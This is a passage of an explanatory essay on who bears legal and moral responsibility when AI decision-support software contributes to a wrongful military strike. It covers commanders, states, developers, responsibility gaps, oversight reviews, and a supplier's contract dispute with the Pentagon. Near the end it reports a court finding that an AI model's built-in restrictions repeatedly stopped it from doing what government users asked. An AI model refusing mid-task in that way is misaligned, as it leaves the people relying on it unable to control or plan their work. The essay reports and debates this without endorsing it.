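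Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*, propose a way round this. They would count a forbidden act as a "crime" even if whoever carried it out was not guilty of anything. A commander could then be held responsible for an unlawful attack by an autonomous system, for example after failing to install an update that would have made the system more accurate. Their proposal would give commanders a strong reason to maintain and supervise software. But Coco finds no support for it in practice or case law, and it would make commanders guilty of failing to prevent crimes that nobody had committed in the usual sense.

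### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do or fail to do, and a claimant doesn't have to identify a guilty individual. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for breaches where appropriate. The analyst's unread note, the neglected database and the hurried approval are all attributed to the same state, so it doesn't matter that no single person was responsible for all three.

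The claimant still has to prove a breach, and states disagree about legal responsibility for accidents. The United States has argued that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction does not in itself violate the law of armed conflict. Switzerland holds that a state remains legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm by its autonomous weapons even if they malfunction. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, traces the difficulty to the law's unclear treatment of mistakes, a problem that predates AI.

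For building 114, the families' lawyers could avoid much of this dispute by arguing that the force failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. That claim depends on whether someone could have sent the drone. It doesn't require a machine error, and there was none, since the software compared an image with a database and reported a match.

Even strong claims seldom reach a judge. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so the families would need their government to sue. Courts in their own country would usually have to respect the attacking state's immunity, which the ICJ upheld in 2012 even for German atrocities in the Second World War. National law may block the case in the attacking state's courts. American law, for example, excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat activities in wartime. The evidence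 about the target will also often be secret.

States sometimes pay without admitting a legal duty. Iran sued the United States at the ICJ over Iran Air Flight 655, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The United States also paid China for the deaths and damage at its embassy in Belgrade. After Kunduz, it offered $6,000 for each person killed. Such payments reach families sooner than a judgment would, but they don't establish what went wrong or oblige anyone to correct a database.

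In 2022, a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled farmstead at Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the government had not adequately shown what information it had relied on to treat the farmstead as a military target. This was only a first-instance ruling, but it suggests that a force that cannot reconstruct why software recommended a building as a target could lose in court for that reason alone.

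### The developer

Product liability lets injured people claim against the maker of a defective product. They may argue that the design was unsafe or that the maker failed to warn users of a danger. A new European Union directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. American courts have been less consistent about whether software is a product.

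The families could argue that the approval screen for building 114 was defective because it presented a match score as confidence in the target and hid the age of the record. The developer would answer that the armed force had supplied the old record, as Palantir said of the data in Maven after the strike on Minab. The developer would add that two people approved the attack, so the approval step meant to keep people in control would help it argue that its product did not cause the deaths.

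In the United States, a developer also has the government-contractor defence. The Supreme Court set it out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine helicopter pilot drowned because he could not open the escape hatch. A manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

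These conditions are easier to meet for a helicopter hatch than for software that changes every few weeks. If the Pentagon bought a standard commercial product, it may never have approved precise specifications for the screen. The defence would also fail if the developer had learned from testing that operators misread the score and had not disclosed this.

An earlier case about decision support suggests a larger obstacle. Families of people who died on Flight 655 sued the US government and the companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It held that the makers of weapons used in combat owe no duty of care to the people the military attacks, even when it has misidentified them. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends, especially to contractors who break their contracts or ignore military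 instructions. A family suing over building 114 would probably have to overcome this protection before a judge considered the screen.

Criminal charges against engineers are less likely still. The Rome Statute covers people who help with a crime, including by providing the means, but only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who carelessly designed a screen had no such purpose. SIPRI adds that several teams and companies may develop a system and commanders may later change its settings, so a prosecutor might not be able to trace the fault to one person. In his Modern War Institute essay, Santoro argues that military justice already has the concepts to distinguish engineers who followed established protocols from those who cut corners or ignored known failures. But a court martial normally has no authority over a software company's civilian staff, so enforcing that distinction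 would require a new law or a contract.

### Should lawyers review the software before anyone uses it?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine, before adopting a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. SIPRI reports that this duty binds only parties to the Protocol, that there are few if any agreed standards for these legal reviews, and that states do not have to publish the results. Many countries have no regular review process.

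A missile clearly needs a legal review, but it's less clear whether a program that nominates targets does. Klaudia Klonowska, an international lawyer, argued in a 2020 article for reviewing AI decision support. Software that changes how a force selects targets affects who dies at least as much as a new fuse does. It may also contain an unlawful rule that no operator would notice. Davison gave the example of a program that learns to mark men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area, which is not a lawful basis for attacking someone. Lawyers could find such a rule by examining the target criteria and training data before the program reached a headquarters.

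The main argument against requiring legal review of decision-support software is that a "means of warfare" inflicts harm, and advice doesn't. If every tool that informs an attack needed a review, lawyers would have to examine maps, radios and spreadsheets. One compromise is to review only software that nominates or ranks targets, or estimates civilian harm. Those functions are close enough to the decision to attack that they count as part of a method of warfare, though states have not agreed on this reading.

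Critics can also argue that decision support is rarely unlawful in itself, because so much depends on the data and the user. A ministry reviewer could not have known that a clinic would move into building 114. But the reviewer could have discovered that the program nominated buildings no matter how old their records were, and could have limited its use to sites that a sensor had observed within the past day. Frequent software updates are a harder problem. Nobody can repeat a full review every week, so the state would need to define which changes require one, such as a new data source, a new kind of target or a marked change in test results.

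A review could also make later cases easier to prove. SIPRI explains that the conditions a review sets can go into users' manuals, so departing from them becomes evidence of what a user knew or intended. If the manual for building 114's system had required a recent image, a commander who struck without one could hardly claim not to have known the danger. Bo also asks when a reviewer who wrongly cleared a system could be criminally responsible for the attack that followed.

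For the strike on building 114, the options are as follows.

| Bearer | What someone would have to prove | Main obstacle | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knowledge that the building was civilian and intent to attack it, or negligence where national law punishes it | An honest belief in the label | Discipline, or a trial under national law |
| Commander, for the order | The same knowledge and intent for a war crime, or a failure to take feasible precautions for a breach of Article 57 | Reliance on staff and software, and no war crime of failing to take precautions | Discipline or loss of command, or a trial if the commander knew |
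| Commander, for subordinates | A crime by a subordinate that the commander should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | The operator committed no crime | Prosecution in other cases, such as deliberate approvals of civilian targets |
| State | A breach by its armed forces, most simply a failure to verify the target | Immunity, lack of a court with jurisdiction, and secret evidence | Compensation, or a payment without admission of liability |
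| Developer | A defect or missing warning that caused the deaths | Protection for combat activities, the contractor defence, and the force's own old data | Damages or a settlement, and contract terms that require warnings about old records |

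## Is it fair to blame the operator, and where else can responsibility be placed?

Even if nobody is legally guilty of the strike on building 114, people can still deserve moral blame for it. They may also owe the families an explanation or an apology, or have to give up a command. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if they had some control over the result and knew what they were doing or could have found out.

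### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*, about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. The rules inside a learning machine change during use, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control what it does.
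3. Therefore, for some of its behaviour, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that does something we would call a war crime if a soldier did it:

1. A force may kill in war only if someone can justly answer for the deaths.
2. The programmers cannot answer for a choice they did not make, provided that they warned the buyer that the machine might choose badly.
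3. The commander cannot answer for it either, because the commander's orders did not determine which target the machine would choose.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's third premise doesn't hold for decision support, because the strike on building 114 happened only after an operator approved it and a commander ordered it. But their decisions meet only the control condition. The operator saw "military storage" and 94 per cent, and could not have known the building was a clinic. If that excuses the operator, and the commander reasonably relied on the operator, there may still be nobody to blame.

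This gap has a different cause from the one Matthias described. The software for building 114 worked as intended, and anyone who knew how old the database entry was could have predicted the danger. Matthias's second premise is more plausible for a language model that leaves the clinic out of a summary of forty reports. Any engineer could have predicted that summaries would sometimes leave out something important, but none could have predicted that particular omission.

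### Known risks, shared blame and plain negligence

One reply is that commanders can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing each mistake. If tests show that 2 per cent of a system's targets are wrong and a commander orders 200 strikes, about four will be wrongful. The commander doesn't know which four, but has chosen to accept them. Whether that choice was justified depends on what the strikes achieved and how easily the commander could have reduced the error rate.

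This reply covers only risks that someone has measured or should have measured. Suppose testers found the 2 per cent rate in open desert, but the true rate in towns is 10 per cent. The 200 strikes would then include about 20 wrongful ones instead of the expected 4. The commander answers for the additional 16 only if he or she could reasonably have been expected to ask where the tests took place. That is a fairly obvious question, so not knowing about the higher rate is a weak excuse in this case.

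Another reply is that people can share responsibility. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armed forces already spread it along the chain of command, and that autonomous weapons don't change this. People who share responsibility can each be fully to blame for their own failure, as when an analyst files a warning where nobody will read it and a commander skips a required check. The danger is that everyone blames someone else, so each person's share needs to correspond to a specific duty.

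Many supposed gaps in responsibility are also just negligence by an institution. Nobody had checked the entry for building 114 for years, which would have been a failure even if the records had been on paper. The armed force can owe the families an explanation, compensation and a corrected database, whether or not any one employee behaved badly.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes several gaps. When something goes wrong, there may be nobody to blame, nobody who must explain what happened, or nobody who had a duty to prevent it. If a summary omits something in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be nobody to blame, but the force can still assign someone to explain the omission and prevent a repeat. That leaves a small group of errors that no reasonable test would have revealed, and these resemble ordinary accidents.

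### The moral crumple zone and "the computer said so"

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described people who are blamed when a complex system fails, even though they had little control over it. She compared them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that blaming them protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

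One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but a light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the display had misled them. The 94 per cent score for building 114 is misleading in much the same way.

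The opposite worry is that people who could have checked will blame the computer. Cummings called this a "moral buffer" in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). An interface can distance people from the consequences of their decisions and let them feel that the computer is responsible.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 supports both worries. An Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber relied on its safety driver to brake in an emergency, but the car gave the driver no useful warning, and she had been watching a television programme on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction in its finding on the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Prosecutors found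 no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

It was fair to blame the driver, because she could have watched the road. It was less fair to charge only her, since Uber had relied on a bored person to notice a rare emergency. Similarly, it is fair to blame an operator for approving a mistaken strike if they could have found the mistake with the time, evidence and authority they had. An operator who approved the rewritten request for building 114, which showed people queuing at the door, would have little excuse. If they approved the original request, most of the blame belongs to whoever decided that an operator needed only thirty seconds and a score to decide.

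A harder case between these two is the operator who realises that nobody can judge a building in thirty seconds but keeps approving targets for months without reporting the problem. That operator shares responsibility for the practice, but less of it if colleagues had lost their posts for complaining earlier.

### Experiments on blame and agency

Experiments suggest that AI advice can make people feel less responsible. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, considering the enemies present and the risk to others nearby. They made these decisions without AI support, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets also reported feeling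 less responsible with either AI than without one.

The researchers also used an indirect measure of the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome. Such measures often rely on judgments of time, because an action and its result seem closer together when people feel they caused the result. On this measure, agency was higher in the morally difficult cases, so the cadets may have felt strongly involved in an attack while reporting less responsibility for it. Neither measure shows how responsible they actually were, and no real person was at risk.

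Orders can have a similar effect. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar and colleagues let participants take money from another person or give that person a mild electric shock. When an experimenter ordered the act, participants judged the time between the act and its result to be longer than when they chose freely, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. An operator in a headquarters may face both a software recommendation and pressure from a superior, but the two experiments do not show how these effects combine.

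Observers tend to blame the person more than the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in cars whose control a human and a machine shared. They warned that the public might react too little to faults in the machine as a result. Their finding fits Elish's account, although they studied drivers and crashes rather than officers and attacks.

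Blame also depends on whether the person followed the AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults cases in which a doctor's treatment decision led to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not protect doctors in the same way. If officers expect to be judged similarly, approving whatever the software suggests may be safest for their careers.

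### From control to responsibility

If responsibility depends on control, assigning it requires finding out who could have changed the outcome. In a targeting cell, much of that control lies in a few settings that operators rarely choose.

| Setting | Who usually controls it | What that person should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for showing an item or sending a ping | The developer sets a default, and the unit's technical staff or commander may change it | Errors that a tested and affordable threshold would have caught, and changes made without a test |
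| Age limit for data | The head of intelligence or the manager of the target database | Targets that rest on records too old for their type, and missing warnings about age |
| Time per decision | The commander, through the pace of the operation | Approvals given faster than anyone could check the evidence |
| Number of requests | The commander and higher headquarters, through target quotas and staffing | A workload that makes careful review impossible |

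An example shows how much these settings can matter. Suppose a cell receives 40 targets a day, four of which are wrong because their records are out of date. The operator has two hours to review them, or three minutes per target, and catches 10 per cent of the mistakes.

| Change | Wrongful approvals a day |
|---|---|
| None | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 |
| Operator catches twice as many mistakes | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 |
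| Age limit removes three of the four outdated records | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Commander sends only ten targets, and the operator has 12 minutes for each and catches 60 per cent | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

The age limit prevents almost three wrongful approvals a day, while even a very large improvement by the operator prevents less than one every two days. Part of the gain in the last row comes from considering fewer targets, but the share of targets that end in a wrongful approval still falls from 9 to 4 per cent. An inquiry that asked only why the operator missed the clinic would therefore overlook the people with the most influence over wrongful approvals.

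Influence over an outcome does not by itself make someone blameworthy. For example, a database manager may know that thousands of records are out of date but have no staff to recheck them. The manager should report the shortage and label the records as out of date. A superior who reads that report and orders the strikes anyway takes on the remaining responsibility. Operators are still responsible for what they control, which includes using the time and evidence they have and saying when these are not enough.

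### Owners, logs and certificates

An armed force can make these duties concrete by naming an owner for each setting. The owner would sign for the setting's value, the reason for it and the next review date. For the age limit on buildings, for example, the head of intelligence might sign for "one day, because a building's use can change". The register should list the person as well as the post, because staff rotate.

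Naming an owner can also create a new crumple zone. If a captain signs for the age limit but a general can order staff to ignore it, the captain is responsible for a limit he or she has little control over. The owner needs the authority to stop the system from nominating targets that break the limit, and the register should record who overrides the limit. The settings also affect one another, so a commander who doubles the number of requests should have to sign for the shorter time operators have for each decision.

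The UK Ministry of Defence has a broader role, the Responsible AI Senior Officer. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a report by these officers. Having such an officer gives outsiders someone to question, but one officer cannot know why a particular headquarters set its threshold at 0.8, so someone also needs to be responsible for each setting.

Investigators also need a log. For building 114, it should contain the database entry and its date, the screen the operator saw, how long it stayed open, and the drone image and public map that the system didn't show. It should also record every change of settings and who made it. Otherwise investigators will have a precise record of the operator's click but none of the meeting that set the time limit, and the blame will again shift towards the operator. Someone outside the unit should keep a copy, so that nobody under investigation can alter it.

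CSET has proposed qualifying operators and certifying units. Owen Daniels, its associate director of analysis, told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026) that service members must be able to recognise when handing a decision to a machine is inappropriate. A qualification should test this ability directly. For example, candidates could review 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and have to catch at least 15 of the wrong ones. A candidate who catches 80 per cent of errors on average would pass about 80 per cent of the time, and one who catches half would pass about 2 per cent of the time. The test must also limit how many correct recommendations a candidate may reject, or people could pass by rejecting everything.

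Even a good test will probably overstate candidates' ability, because they are rested and know that mistakes are coming. It also reveals little about what happens after an operator raises a doubt. Certifying the whole unit could cover this. Examiners might plant an outdated record in an exercise and see whether an analyst's warning reaches the commander before the simulated strike. The unit should repeat the exercise after a major software update, because operators may have learned to spot mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

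After a real strike, investigators could use the log to rerun the data through the same software version, changing one setting at a time. If a one-day age limit would have removed building 114 from the list but a higher threshold would not, they would know to question the owner of the age limit. A replay can't show what a less hurried operator would have done, so investigators would still have to interview people.

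People involved in a targeting error may stay silent if what they say can end their careers. The US Air Force addresses this problem by holding two investigations after serious aircraft accidents. In the safety investigation, witnesses can speak under a promise of confidentiality, while a separate legal investigation gathers evidence for public release and possible discipline. Militaries could investigate targeting errors the same way, although victims' families would reasonably object if the only findings that explained the deaths were confidential.

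### What two American reviews found

The Pentagon has only part of this system. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability Office's October 2026 review of responsible AI, explains that a central office issues the guidance and the military services and agencies carry it out. This makes sense for 378 reported uses of AI, but it works only if each organisation knows its duties. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the Pentagon had plenty of principals but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times.

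EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives fuller results from the survey of ten projects discussed above, which ran from June to August 2025. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight. Six had identified risks in operating their system. The other four had not, perhaps because their systems were safer or because nobody had looked hard enough.

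KJZZ reports that four projects had requirements that were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets, while EconoTimes reports that none of the requirements for the same four projects matched them. The second account is more serious, because a project with a few poorly aligned requirements might still follow most of the tenets.

Coordination was also weak. The working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four organisations said more collaboration could have eased problems they faced during that time. When the council resumed, it had no charter defining its members' duties. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

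The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that two older recommendations are still open, one to specify which organisations have which duties in AI collaboration and one to name an owner and a timeline for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce. In a January speech that KJZZ quotes, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some projects, but a charter and a list of who is responsible for what would hardly delay any of them.

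The other review concerns civilian harm in general, not AI. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions to prevent, investigate and respond to such harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. It had not fully completed any by the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025.

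Some of the delay came from unclear ownership. The committee in charge did not choose which offices had primary responsibility for the actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. In February 2025, two senior officials proposed major changes. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but commands had already started to dismantle the work. They lost or reassigned staff, stopped the committee's meetings and ended funding for a shared data platform that had been due to start on 1 October 2025.

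That platform could have helped investigators compare strikes and find repeated errors. According to The Intercept (2026), the American commander overseeing the war in Iran said in May that his forces had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. A force that cannot confirm it hit a school cannot begin to investigate which setting or person was responsible.

The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy partly agreed with the recommendations but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. A former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept. Just Security reads the findings as evidence that the Pentagon is breaking its policy and federal law.

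### The supplier's share

A supplier also controls part of the outcome. It chooses the training data and default thresholds, knows the test results and may restrict how customers use its product. But according to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy specifies that responsible AI means using models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications.

Anthropic, whose Claude models supplied Maven's language functions, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company asked during negotiations to exclude two uses of Claude. It objected to fully autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable, and to mass domestic surveillance of Americans because it considered this a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon insisted that all lawful uses be allowed. In late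 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

The Pentagon's argument is about who controls military operations. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of a D.C. Circuit panel accepted that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to work during a mission. This is a serious point about responsibility, because a commander cannot fairly answer for a mission if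 a company can stop a tool from working halfway through.

Anthropic argues that a contractor may set limits without being a saboteur. In its petition for a rehearing, it objects that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition, arguing that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a supply chain risk designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security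 Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

Neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have kept Claude out of ordinary decision support, in which a person approves each target. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that the company's terms of service set wider limits, barring battlefield management and weapons development. Yet the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

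A better division of responsibility would separate limits on use from warnings about the system. A supplier can reasonably refuse a use before signing a contract, while the commander still has time to choose another tool, but a refusal during an operation should be rare and predictable. If the Pentagon insists on permission for all lawful uses, it takes responsibility for choosing among them. The supplier still has to disclose what it knows about the system, such as a tendency to leave contrary evidence out of summaries, and announce changes that could make earlier test results unreliable. Since a reorganisation in August 2025, Michael's office has also overseen the Pentagon's responsible AI work, so the official fighting one supplier's restrictions also supervises the staff who are supposed to assess the risks.

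The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. As Steptoe explains, the law in the California case required a bad motive, which the judge did not find, but the appeals majority held that the other law did not require one. The dissenting judge thought both laws required a bad motive.

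Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to have become public by early December. Until the courts reverse the surviving designation, Pentagon contractors that rely on Claude risk breaking their contracts.
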